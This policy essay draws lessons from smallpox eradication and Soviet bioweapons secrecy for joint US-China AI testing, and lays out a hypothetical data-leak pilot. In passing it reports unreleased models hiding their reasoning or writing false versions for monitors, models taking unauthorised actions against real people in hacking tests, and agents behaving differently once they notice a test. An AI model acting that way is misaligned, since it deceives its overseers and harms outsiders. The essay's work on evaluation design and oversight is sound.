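The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, but WHO did not declare the disease eradicated until May 1980. A mistake would have been dangerous because countries were going to stop vaccinating. For two years, staff searched for cases and documented what they found. Independent groups spent about three weeks in a country, checking its records and visiting whatever areas they chose. In December 1979, a commission of experts reviewed each country's searches and special studies. Its members could specify what further evidence they needed.

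Two years was a sensible wait only because searches for smallpox had improved so much. Even if each new round of cases took three weeks, a surviving chain of infection would have passed through at least 34 people in that time, each with a rash. If health workers had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each case, the chance of missing all 34 would be 0.9³⁴, or about 2.8%. If they noticed only one case in a hundred, as they did in 1967, it would be about 71%.

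AI testers cannot wait for a danger to die out, because developers keep producing new models. The campaign's handling of expired vaccine is a better guide. When a batch passed its expiry date, field staff could send a sample to the reference laboratories, which extended the date by a year if the vaccine was still strong enough. A certificate for an AI model could similarly cover one version, expire after a fixed period, and require a new test for renewal.

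### How much did WHO add?

CSIS, in a joint project with the Brookings Institution, gives three reasons for the campaign's success. WHO brought the two sides together, eradication suited the interests of both, and health experts could work fairly independently of politics. CSIS considers WHO's role the most important and quotes the official history, which also puts the existence of an international organisation first. WHO published that history and Henderson helped write it, so a favourable view of WHO could be expected.

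Plenty of evidence shows that WHO was not enough. It had adopted smallpox eradication as a goal in 1959 but achieved little in the next seven years. Its director-general, Marcolino Candau, opposed the larger programme because he expected it to fail like the malaria campaign. The World Health Assembly approved it in 1966 with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Henderson believed that Candau asked for an American director so that the United States would take the blame. *A Pox on Smallpox*, a review of Henderson's memoir in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that WHO's six regional offices were "passive and uncooperative", and that he bypassed them when necessary.

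Support from a single country could also achieve a great deal. With American staff and money, 20 countries in west and central Africa had eliminated smallpox by 1970, and their programme became a model for other countries.

Some of the later work would probably have been harder for American or Soviet officials to do alone. During Ethiopia's revolution, smallpox teams were the only people allowed to travel outside the capital, and when armed groups kidnapped them, the United Nations helped get them released. WHO collected vaccine in Geneva from many donors and sent it wherever it was needed. Most importantly, it could test Soviet and American vaccine by the same rules and tell every government that it was safe to stop vaccinating, an assurance few would have accepted from either superpower.

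Aligned interests and independent experts don't explain the success by themselves either. The malaria campaign also had capable experts, American money and WHO support, but it failed against a more difficult disease. With only one successful eradication to study, nobody can say how much each cause contributed. WHO seems to have mattered least in getting the smallpox campaign started, and most when somebody had to judge the work of both superpowers.

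### Possible hosts for AI testing

Several organisations could take on that role for AI. The table compares them as of late 2026.

| Host | Membership | Technical ability | Legal powers | Acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States but not China | Strong, with three joint exercises completed | None of its own | Doubtful for China, which had no part in designing it |
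| UN bodies | Nearly every country, including both rivals | Little experience of testing models | None to demand access to a model | Probably for China; unlikely for the Trump administration |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | China and the other countries that joined its launch in July 2026 | Unproven, though Chinese laboratories could help | No known power over foreign developers | Very unlikely for the United States |
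| Singapore | One country, which also belongs to the network | Strong, with experience in English and Mandarin | Its own courts and contract law, but none over models kept abroad | Probably the best chance |
| Manchester Compact | Planned through the G20, which includes both | None of its own; Britain's institute is strong | None yet; Britain is seeking agreed principles | Uncertain until there is a text |

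The international network has by far the most experience with joint testing. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the aim of the network's third exercise as better testing methods, "not ranking models", which should appeal to governments that fear embarrassment. But China would be joining a network that the United States and its partners built without it, and the United States has been absent from the last two exercises. Some members also have powers at home that the network cannot use. The European Commission, for example, can demand access to the most capable models on the European market.

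UN bodies have the widest membership and would suit Beijing, which wants developing countries to take part. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its 40 experts assess existing research and do not run tests. American politics is a greater obstacle, since Trump rejects global control of AI. His first administration accused WHO of being too "China-centric" during the covid pandemic. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so the organisation could not serve both superpowers today as it once did.

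China's own organisation may become useful for sharing technology and training testers in its member countries, but an American company would be very unlikely to send a model to it. The United States took seven years to support a smallpox programme that the Soviet Union had proposed, even though WHO ran it.

Britain has a newer plan. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. An advantage of the G20 is that both rivals will take part. But it has no permanent staff, so another body would have to do the testing even if the compact succeeded.

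Singapore could host the joint tests. Its institute led the network's tests of data leaks and published its own low score on the first exercise, along with the settings that caused it. American and Chinese companies already settle commercial disputes in Singapore, so if one side broke a contract on access and deletion of data, the other could seek a remedy there. But Singapore is small and depends on good relations with both powers, and either could pressure it over an unwelcome result.

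The host need not do the testing itself. WHO provided the mandate and the rules for smallpox vaccine, and paid outside laboratories to apply them. Similarly, the US-China dialogue or a G20 agreement could authorise a joint test, and Singapore's institute could run it.

The tester may not have to be neutral. Canada and the Netherlands both belonged to NATO, but the Soviet Union still sent them its vaccine for testing and corrected the faults they found. It had helped write the manual, and its laboratories could repeat the egg test on the same reference vaccine. China might accept results from Singapore, or perhaps from Britain, if Chinese testers could also help write the rules and repeat the tests.

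## When a partner conceals a weapons programme

For years, the Soviet Union donated most of the vaccine for the smallpox eradication campaign while its military scientists developed the virus as a weapon. There is no sign that the campaign's foreign staff knew about the weapon. WHO's laboratories could test whether the Soviet vaccine was strong enough, but those tests could not show what other Soviet laboratories were doing with the virus.

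### From vaccine research to a weapon

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in about 1928. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) describes how it came to include smallpox. In 1954 the defence ministry took over an institute in Zagorsk, near Moscow, where researchers first sought better ways to immunise people against the disease. In the 1960s they received orders to make weapons from viruses, including smallpox. The programme tested its weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea.

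Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, lists smallpox among the weapons developed before the programme expanded in the early 1970s, and thinks it was perhaps the most powerful of them. Its intended use is less certain because the Soviet war plans remain secret, but Zilinskas suggests that the Soviet Union could have spread smallpox among Americans who had survived a nuclear war.

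Defensive research and weapons research often took place in the same institutes, sometimes under people with strong medical credentials. Yefim Smirnov, who directed the weapons programme until 1985, had earlier been the Soviet minister of health. A foreign visitor could not safely assume that a medical institute did only medical work.

### The outbreak in Aralsk

In the late summer of 1971, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. Ten people fell ill and three died. Health workers vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in less than two weeks and stopped almost all travel in and out of the city. International rules required the Soviet government to report the outbreak to WHO, but it did not.

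These facts come from a secret Soviet medical report, which Tucker and Zilinskas published in translation. Zilinskas's later paper dates the outbreak to 1972 and reports five deaths, but the Soviet report is better evidence.

The first patient was a young fisheries researcher on the *Lev Berg*, a ship that had been sailing around the Aral Sea since mid-July. The Soviet doctors thought she had probably caught smallpox in one of the ports. Alan Zelicoff, an American physician who analysed the report for Tucker and Zilinskas, suspects that virus from a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye reached the ship.

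Part of Zelicoff's argument is that all three deaths were from haemorrhagic smallpox, a rare form that causes severe bleeding. In a study from Madras, only 240 of 10,857 patients (2.2%) had this form. At that rate, the chance of three or more cases among ten patients is about 1 in 900. But anyone who searches a small outbreak for odd features will probably find one, and none of the three had received the vaccine. The figure is consistent with an unusually dangerous strain but doesn't prove there was one.

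More direct evidence came in 2001, when Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general and former Soviet chief sanitary physician, spoke to the newspaper *Moscow News* about the deaths in Aralsk. RFE/RL quotes him as saying, "They were testing a strong strain of smallpox." A weapons test is still the most likely cause, although Burgasov gave no year and Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain* presents the route from the island to the ship as Zelicoff's belief.

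The report also mentions antibody tests at a laboratory in Moscow. Zelicoff thinks this was probably the Institute for Viral Preparations, one of WHO's two main laboratories for diagnosing smallpox. If he is right, scientists who confirmed other countries' cases for WHO also confirmed an outbreak that their own government hid from WHO.

### Did the eradication campaign help the weapons programme?

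The most direct claim that smallpox cooperation aided the Soviet weapons programme comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official of the programme who defected to the United States in 1992. He identified the weapon's strain as India-1967 and said that Soviet visitors had brought it home from India, where they were helping to fight smallpox.

This is plausible, because the campaign gave Soviet doctors a good reason to collect samples abroad. Tucker notes in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that the Moscow and Atlanta laboratories acquired the world's largest collections of smallpox strains through their work for WHO. The Defense Department had worried about this kind of benefit when it objected to the polio exchange in the 1950s.

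The Soviet Union did not need the smallpox eradication campaign to obtain the virus. Travellers had been bringing smallpox into the country for years, and research on a smallpox weapon may have begun in the 1950s. At most, the campaign probably gave the weapons programme a wider choice of strains.

| Claim | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union hid an outbreak in Aralsk | The Soviet medical report | Documented |
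| It ran an illegal weapons programme after 1975 | President Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992; accounts by many former staff | Very strong, despite later Russian denials |
| It developed smallpox as a weapon | Defectors, other former staff and Burgasov | Strong, though the official papers remain secret |
| A weapons test caused the Aralsk outbreak | Burgasov's account and the ship's route | Likely |
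| It stockpiled several tons of the virus | Alibek | Mainly one defector's word |
| The weapon's strain came from health work in India | Alibek | Mainly one defector's word |

Defectors may exaggerate to seem important to their new hosts, or be wrong about matters outside their own work. Zilinskas points out that even managers in the civilian part of the programme lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. Defectors' accounts are most reliable on what they did themselves, and on points where people who stayed in Russia agree with them.

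### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet biological weapons programme was secret, but it was not illegal until the 1970s. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972 and ratified in 1975, banned making and storing them as well.

The Soviet leadership decided to expand its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It set up Biopreparat, a network of some 40 sites that officially made medicines. By the late 1980s, according to Tucker and Zilinskas, the whole weapons programme employed about 60,000 people.

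The BWC had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty's definition of a weapon was also hard to apply, because it covered germs and toxins in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb, and an inspector who sees only the culture can't tell which. AI testing has a similar problem, because a red team's best attack on a model looks much like a criminal's.

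The treaty also did nothing to convince Soviet officials that the United States was keeping its word. President Richard Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, and journalists watched the destruction of the stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers went on wrongly telling Soviet scientists that the American programme continued in secret, and a visit to one site could not disprove the claim.

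Both governments had made this distrust worse by lying. In his testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg described decades of false Soviet accusations that the United States was using germ weapons. American intelligence spread false stories that the United States was still making such weapons after 1969. Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue in their history that these stories may have led Soviet officials to produce more anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). A government that exaggerates its secret AI models to worry a rival could likewise lead that rival to build more of its own.

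### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over part of the city and six villages. At least 66 people died, though Tucker and Zilinskas put the number at 85 or more. When the American government asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

The story was well chosen, because anthrax does infect livestock and people catch it from meat. In 1988 Burgasov and two other Soviet doctors presented the story to scientists in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the case for years, found it plausible.

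The truth came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples that showed the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson took a team to the city, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Tissue samples and a map settled the question fairly quickly, after medical records and expert witnesses had misled a capable scientist for years. The denial also gave the programme time to continue elsewhere. The plant closed soon after the accident, but its work moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

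Insiders eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek defected three years later. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and concluded that the agencies had no firm evidence of an offensive programme, let alone a smallpox weapon. The agencies seem to have first heard about the smallpox work from Pasechnik, 18 years after the outbreak in Aralsk. Other countries imposed no sanctions for the deception, and none of the people responsible faced international condemnation.

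### What the vaccine could and could not prove

The Soviet Union's honesty about vaccine was not evidence that it was honest about weapons. A government with a secret weapons programme had as much reason to supply good vaccine as one without, since both wanted to protect their people and improve their reputation.

The vaccine still worked despite the deception. Dutch and Canadian technicians had tested it, vaccinated people became immune, and searchers in dozens of countries found no more cases. WHO had designed the campaign so that it could check what mattered to eradication without relying on Soviet good faith.

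A more serious objection is that eradicating smallpox made the hidden weapon more valuable. After 1980 most countries stopped vaccinating, and each year more people had no immunity to the disease. WHO asked laboratories to destroy their stocks of the virus or send them to approved centres, but it had no power to check that they did and, Tucker writes, relied on their good faith. If Alibek is right, one of the two governments entrusted with the remaining virus also had tons of it in military stocks.

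The Soviet smallpox weapon became more dangerous to its owner, because Soviet civilians were losing their immunity too. Without eradication, ten more years of smallpox at the 1967 rate would have killed about 20 million people. Vaccination was also hard to justify once the disease was gone, because the vaccine occasionally killed healthy people.

Governments could have stopped routine vaccination without relying on Soviet honesty if they had kept enough vaccine for an emergency. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that several countries kept vaccinating their soldiers as a precaution. But when officials worried about a smallpox attack in the 1990s, vaccine was scarce and few doctors knew the disease, because governments had mistakenly treated the end of natural smallpox as the end of all danger from the virus.

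Destroying the official stocks would not remove that danger either. Lev Sandakhchiev wrote in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that destroying civilian research stocks would not answer questions about secret military work. He had an interest in keeping his collection, since he directed Vector, the Siberian laboratory that has held Russia's official stock since 1994, and Alibek had named Vector as part of the weapons programme. His point is still correct, because destroying a stock of virus, like deleting a file of model weights, does not show that nobody kept a copy.

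### Models that nobody submits

A joint AI test has the same limit. Fingerprints and re-runs can establish how the submitted model behaved, but they reveal nothing about a stronger model on other computers.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some reportedly hide their reasoning or write a false version for the people monitoring them.

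OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist.

The comparison with the Soviet programme is partly unfair to the companies, because no treaty forbids them to keep a model private and they have shown some of what their unreleased models can do, such as prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Beijing would learn little about those models from a public model's good test result, and Washington would have the same difficulty with any private or military models in China. The gap between public and private models may also widen, because some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

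A simple calculation shows why a good result should not reassure anyone about hidden models. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China is concealing a dangerous model. If China is concealing one, it will submit a safer model instead. Whether or not it is hiding anything, its submitted model has, say, a 90% chance of passing. After a pass, the chance of a hidden model is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3,

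exactly what it was before.

Officials might learn more by asking to test China's strongest model, but an honest government could also refuse, to protect trade secrets. If honest governments refuse half the time and dishonest ones 90% of the time, a refusal raises the probability that China is being dishonest from 30% to only about 44%.

Outsiders may depend on insiders to learn about dangerous hidden models, as they did with the Soviet weapons. Mills's sources could speak to a reporter without leaving their country. Chinese employees would probably run a much greater risk by doing so, so silence from Chinese laboratories is weak evidence that they have no such models.

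### Findings that governments keep secret

Sometimes the result of a test is too dangerous to share. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

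If an American and a Chinese team had been testing models for this ability together, the Americans would almost certainly have stopped sharing at that point. They would have had a good reason, since anyone who knew the methods might be able to attack systems that people still use. But a government building a weapon could give the same reason, so a partner can't easily tell responsible secrecy from preparation for an attack.

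Secrecy also has drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. Without that information, people online spread rumours that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. After about a week of these rumours, the companies said there was no immediate threat. A rival government would have even more reason than the public to assume the worst.

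Sharing only the conclusion is safer than sharing the method, but it can still do harm. After the Second World War, the American scientist Theodor Rosebury published an article and a book on biological warfare. Some Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. A joint report finding that a model can do something dangerous could likewise persuade a government to fund work on the same ability, even if the report left out every prompt.

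### Keeping the test and its claims narrow

The partners can avoid most of the risk of passing on dangerous methods if each country runs its own tests of biology and code-breaking. They also need a rule for accidental discoveries, because a harmless test can turn up something serious. If a tester finds a method that works against many models or real systems, the team should stop that part of the test, tell the affected developers, and leave the method out of the joint report. The team can note in the report that it left something out.

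False assurance comes mainly from what the partners claim. A joint result should give the model's version, the date, the tasks and the number of failures. Both sides can check a claim such as "this version leaked private data in 12 of 3,000 tasks", but they cannot check "Chinese models are safe" or "the two countries' AI systems are under control". The partners should also state that their report does not cover unreleased or military models.

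The partners could also ask each developer to state whether it has a stronger model that it did not submit. A developer could lie, as Soviet officials did about anthrax, and the Soviet case suggests that it might face few consequences if the lie were exposed. An honest answer would still help readers see how much the test had missed.

Narrow claims will disappoint politicians, who would rather announce at a summit that they have made AI safer. They may be tempted to reward a good result by, for example, loosening export controls or monitoring the other side's laboratories less. That would repeat the mistake over smallpox, when countries let their defences lapse because of a success that gave no evidence about secret stocks. Governments should relax a precaution only if the test examined the danger that the precaution guards against.

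## A worked plan for a first US-China joint test

Suppose an American and a Chinese testing body agree to test whether AI agents leak private data while doing office work in English and Chinese. They build the agents on two models that companies have already released, one from each country. This pilot is hypothetical, and neither government has proposed it.

In a typical task, an agent must send a new employee's start date to an outside payroll company. The employee's file also contains a medical note, and the fictional employer's rules forbid sending medical details to outsiders. The agent passes if it sends the date to the right address and reveals nothing it shouldn't. It can fail by leaking the note, refusing the task or trying but not getting the message sent, and the testers record which failure occurred.

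The pilot would mainly test whether the two bodies can produce results that both believe, though it would also provide some information about leaks.

### Who could run it

The obvious American candidate is the government's testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has plenty of experience testing Chinese models. NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 among its recent work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the centre and Britain's institute tested another Chinese model's hacking ability in July 2026.

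The centre's official duties are more of a problem. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates "adversary" systems, looks for backdoors in them, and works to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether such a partner was testing their model or investigating it. A non-profit tester such as METR would look less threatening, but it could not commit the American government to anything.

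On the Chinese side, the Shanghai AI Lab has the clearest technical record, since it has developed its own tests for extreme risks. It also builds models, so the pilot should use models from another developer. The China AI Safety and Development Association has more official standing but is a network of institutions, not a laboratory. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, is another possibility. Perhaps the simplest arrangement is for the association to sign the agreement and the Shanghai lab to do the testing.

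Singapore and South Korea gave no cost or staffing figures for their data-leak test, the closest precedent. For a rough American estimate, IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, six people for nine months would cost nearly $1.6 million, or about $2 million with IFP's allowances for overhead, contractors and computing.

That is nearly a seventh of the centre's budget, which IFP puts at $15 million for the 2026 financial year. The president has requested $27 million for 2027, but IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million to do everything the government already expects. The pilot would therefore take staff away from other work unless it had separate funding.

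### The agreement, the host and the models

The two governments' AI dialogue could authorise the pilot, but it would be an unreliable basis for it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, which doesn't clearly cover running a test. The first round also took place inside the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AsiaOne expects tariff cuts and the tariff truce to stay unsettled until the December summit in Miami. A quarrel about tariffs could easily stop an AI test that depended on the same officials.

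A short written agreement between the two testing bodies would be a better choice. Participants in the dialogue would approve it once, and the pilot would have its own budget and end date. Scientists could start sooner without any agreement, but they would have no political cover if someone at home objected. A formal treaty would give them more cover but would take years.

Besides listing people and material, the agreement should specify what happens to the tasks and records if one side leaves. It should also state that no result obliges either government to do anything. A joint test goes further than MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for now, but this clause would at least exclude the bargaining they warn against.

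Singapore's institute could host the test, since both sides might accept it. Its work would be mostly clerical. It would keep the sealed tasks, draw lots to decide who runs which task, and record the digital fingerprints of files. The two bodies could run the test without a host, but each would then have to trust the other with the sealed tasks.

Both models should have public weights, so that each body can run its own copy. More American offices probably use the stronger private models, but the two bodies would have to test those over the internet, and access can end without warning. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. The government has since lifted the restriction, but a Chinese team in the middle of a test would have had to stop.

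Nobody can cut off the testers' access to a model they have already downloaded, but the pilot would reveal little about private models.

### Writing and sealing the tasks

Each body would write 450 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Singapore could write them all instead, which would avoid some arguments, but then neither rival would have much say in what counts as a fair test. If one rival wrote them all, the other could blame the tasks for any bad result.

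The partners could take their main categories from the first round of the Singapore-Korea test. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why an agent might leak data:

- It fails to see that the information is sensitive in itself, as a password is.
- It overlooks who will receive the message, and sends internal notes to an outsider.
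- It breaks a written rule, such as a company's policy on sharing customer records.

Tasks with a written rule suit this pilot best, because they avoid disputes over American and Chinese law.

Before the test, each side would open 50 of the other's tasks, chosen by lot, and check them for bad translations, broken tools and unfair questions. Both sides would then use these 100 tasks for practice. The other 800 would stay sealed until the test began. Opening more tasks would catch more mistakes but protect fewer tasks. Opening one in nine should show whether a side writes its tasks carelessly, while keeping most tasks usable for later tests.

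The partners should choose models whose weights were public before anyone wrote a task, so that developers could not have trained them on the tasks. Someone could still adjust the agent software (the instructions and tools around the model) to suit a leaked task, so both bodies should agree on the software and give the host its fingerprint before they open anything.

The tasks also need to look like real work. In earlier tests, Singapore's institute found that agents tended to treat a scenario as artificial when it contained obviously fake phone numbers and email addresses. Singapore and South Korea used more convincing details. They also had a second AI model play the user, which made conversations more natural, but this model sometimes invented details or requested extra work. The pilot should instead give the agents fixed instructions, which are less realistic but identical in both countries.

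### Scoring the agents

In the first round of the Singapore-Korea test, each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models. The best model met every condition in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and the agent software. The two institutes' figures for completely safe runs differed by up to 22 percentage points. After they refined the design, those figures differed by at most 8 points in the results they reported in June.

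Because the US and China are rivals, a 31-point gap between their results could cause the pilot to fail. Both sides should therefore use identical agent software, even though using separate versions would show how much the results depend on the software.

Each task would have between 5 and 15 yes-or-no conditions, as in the Singapore-Korea test. In that test, people in each country disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of the safety verdicts they checked. One common mistake was to count a leak when an agent had only read a confidential file.

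A simple program can do the first part of the scoring more reliably. The testers would make every secret a unique invented number or phrase, and the program would search for it in everything the agent sent out. It would give the same result in Washington and Shanghai. However, it would miss a paraphrased leak, such as "he's having heart surgery" instead of the exact medical note.

Two AI judges, one American and one Chinese, would look for those. People from both bodies would then grade every run on which the judges disagreed, and a random tenth of the rest. Using only people would be more accurate but very slow, and using a single AI judge would make the verdicts depend on one country's model.

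The partners could start the detailed rules from a list of practices for automated testing that the international network of AI institutes has agreed on. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the list. Because the Chinese body is outside the network, it should be free to renegotiate any of these practices.

### How many tasks the test needs

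The host would split the 800 sealed tasks at random, 400 for each body. Each body would run its 400 on both models. The two bodies would then have separate estimates of each model's pass rate, which would differ somewhat even if both had done everything correctly.

If the true pass rate is *p* and each side runs *n* independently drawn tasks, chance alone will keep the gap within

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

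in 95% of such tests. Assume a true rate of 40%, close to the best model's result in Singapore. With 400 tasks per side, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.48/400), or about 7 percentage points. To bring it down to 3 points, the partners need 0.48 × (1.96/0.03)² tasks per side, which is about 2,050. The number is so large because halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

| Tasks per side | Margin for chance, in points | How often chance produces a gap of 5 points or more | How often a real difference of 5 points would exceed the margin |
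|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 | 1 time in 3 | 18% |
| 400 | 6.8 | 1 time in 7 | 30% |
| 800 | 4.8 | 1 time in 24 | 53% |
| 2,050 | 3.0 | 1 time in 900 | 90% |

The row for 200 applies to a single language, since half of each body's 400 tasks are in English and half in Chinese.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Writing ten versions of one task with different names and documents saves a lot of effort, but an agent that fails one version will often fail the others. Suppose each side's 400 tasks consist of ten versions of each of 40 basic tasks, and results for versions of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. The effective number of tasks is then 400/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 108, and the margin grows from 7 points to 13.

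The main expense of a larger test would be writing enough separate tasks. Two sets of 2,050 make 4,100 tasks, which would take about nine person-years to write at half a day each.

### An argument over five points

Suppose the American body reports a 40% pass rate for the Chinese model and the Chinese body reports 45%. People in Beijing and Washington may each accuse the other country's body of skewing the result in its own country's favor.

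With 400 tasks per side, neither accusation has much support, because chance alone produces a gap this large about one time in seven. But the two bodies couldn't claim to have confirmed each other's results either, since a test of this size would usually miss a real 5-point difference between their methods.

With 2,050 tasks per side, chance would hardly ever explain the gap, so the partners should look for a cause. The cause might well be innocent. The 31-point gap between Singapore and South Korea was also far too big to be chance, but it didn't come from cheating.

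Investigating by re-running the same tasks takes less work than writing thousands more. Agents' results vary between runs, so a small sample would not be very informative. With only 400 tasks on each side, the two bodies may as well exchange and re-run them all.

They would then compare the results task by task. Suppose the Americans re-run the Chinese body's 400 tasks and again find a pass rate of 40% instead of 45%, which is 160 passes instead of 180. If the two bodies disagree on 40 tasks, the Chinese body must have recorded the pass on 30 of them and the American body on 10. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 450, so something in the set-ups or the marking almost certainly differs. If they disagree on 100 tasks, the same 5-point gap means a split of 60 to 40, which is much weaker evidence because chance would produce one at least that uneven about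 one time in 18.

Making several comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. Two models in two languages give four gaps to examine, and even if nothing is wrong, there is roughly a 19% chance that at least one will exceed its margin. The partners should name the main comparison in advance and write down how they will calculate it. NIST's AI 800-3 guidance similarly argues that evaluators should be explicit about the statistical model behind their analysis.

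If the main gap is too large to be due to chance, engineers from both bodies would have two weeks to compare their records of the disputed tasks. If they can't find the cause, the host would run those tasks with each side's set-up. If that doesn't explain the gap either, the joint report would give both figures and describe the disagreement. Singapore would not decide who was right, because although a ruling would be quicker, the losing side could reject it and blame Singapore.

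Exchanging all the tasks brings the total to 3,200 runs. If a fifth of them need human marking, and two people each spend 20 minutes on every one, the marking would take about 430 hours, or 11 weeks of one person's time.

### Publishing the results

The partners should agree on the report's layout before the test, leaving blanks for the numbers. For each model, the report would give the pass rate, leak rate and rate of unfinished tasks, with both bodies' figures side by side. Singapore and South Korea kept their models anonymous, but with one model from each country, readers would soon guess which models were tested, so the report may as well name them. It should not rank them. Each side could add a page of comments.

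Separate reports would be easier to write, but each government could then publish only the half it liked. Publishing nothing would avoid embarrassment, but other testers could learn nothing from the pilot and officials would have little to show for it.

The American centre might not get permission to publish. In a letter of 26 June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings. The centre published its assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so it didn't stop altogether. But if it published findings about Chinese models and withheld those about American ones, Beijing would have good reason to refuse a joint test. The written agreement should therefore include both governments' permission to publish. If the two bodies can't agree on a text within 60 days, the host would release the tables without commentary.

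### When to stop and when to enlarge the test

The partners should stop the test at once if an agent reaches anything outside the test computers. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests at Britain's institute, which then changed its procedures. Office tasks are much less risky, but an agent with a working email account could still write to strangers. The pilot should run on computers with no internet connection, and every email address should lead to a simulated mailbox.

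They should also stop if a task turns out to contain a real person's data, or if more than 5% of the tasks in the practice round are faulty. If either side fails to hand over its full records for more than 1% of runs, the test should pause until it does. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, but it is easier to agree on them before either side knows which country the results will embarrass.

The partners could move to 2,050 tasks per side if four things had gone well:

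- Both bodies delivered complete records.
- People from the two countries gave the same verdict on at least 95% of the runs they marked.
- The partners had explained any gap too large for chance.
- The joint report came out on time.

The pass rates should not affect this decision. If both agents leaked constantly but the two bodies agreed on how often, the pilot would have worked. A larger test could use the same models, and a later one could try private models through their companies' interfaces. More dangerous subjects should wait until the partners have completed both tests.

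### How the pilot could fail

| Failure | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One side withholds records | In the practice round it sends summaries instead of full records, or a security office starts to review every file | Pause before opening the sealed tasks |
| A government cancels for political reasons | Meetings lose their dates, travel approvals stall, or diplomats replace the engineers | Finish the current stage remotely and let both sides keep the practice tasks |
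| Tasks leak | Phrases that exist only in the task files turn up online, or a newer model does much better on old tasks than on fresh ones | Retire the leaked tasks and draw new ones |
| Officials use the results as propaganda | Someone asks for early figures, a ranking or only the other country's results | Release nothing until both sides have finished their re-runs, then publish all the tables together |
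| The agents notice that they are in a test | Their notes mention a test, or they leak less in scenarios that look artificial | Report the two kinds of scenario separately |
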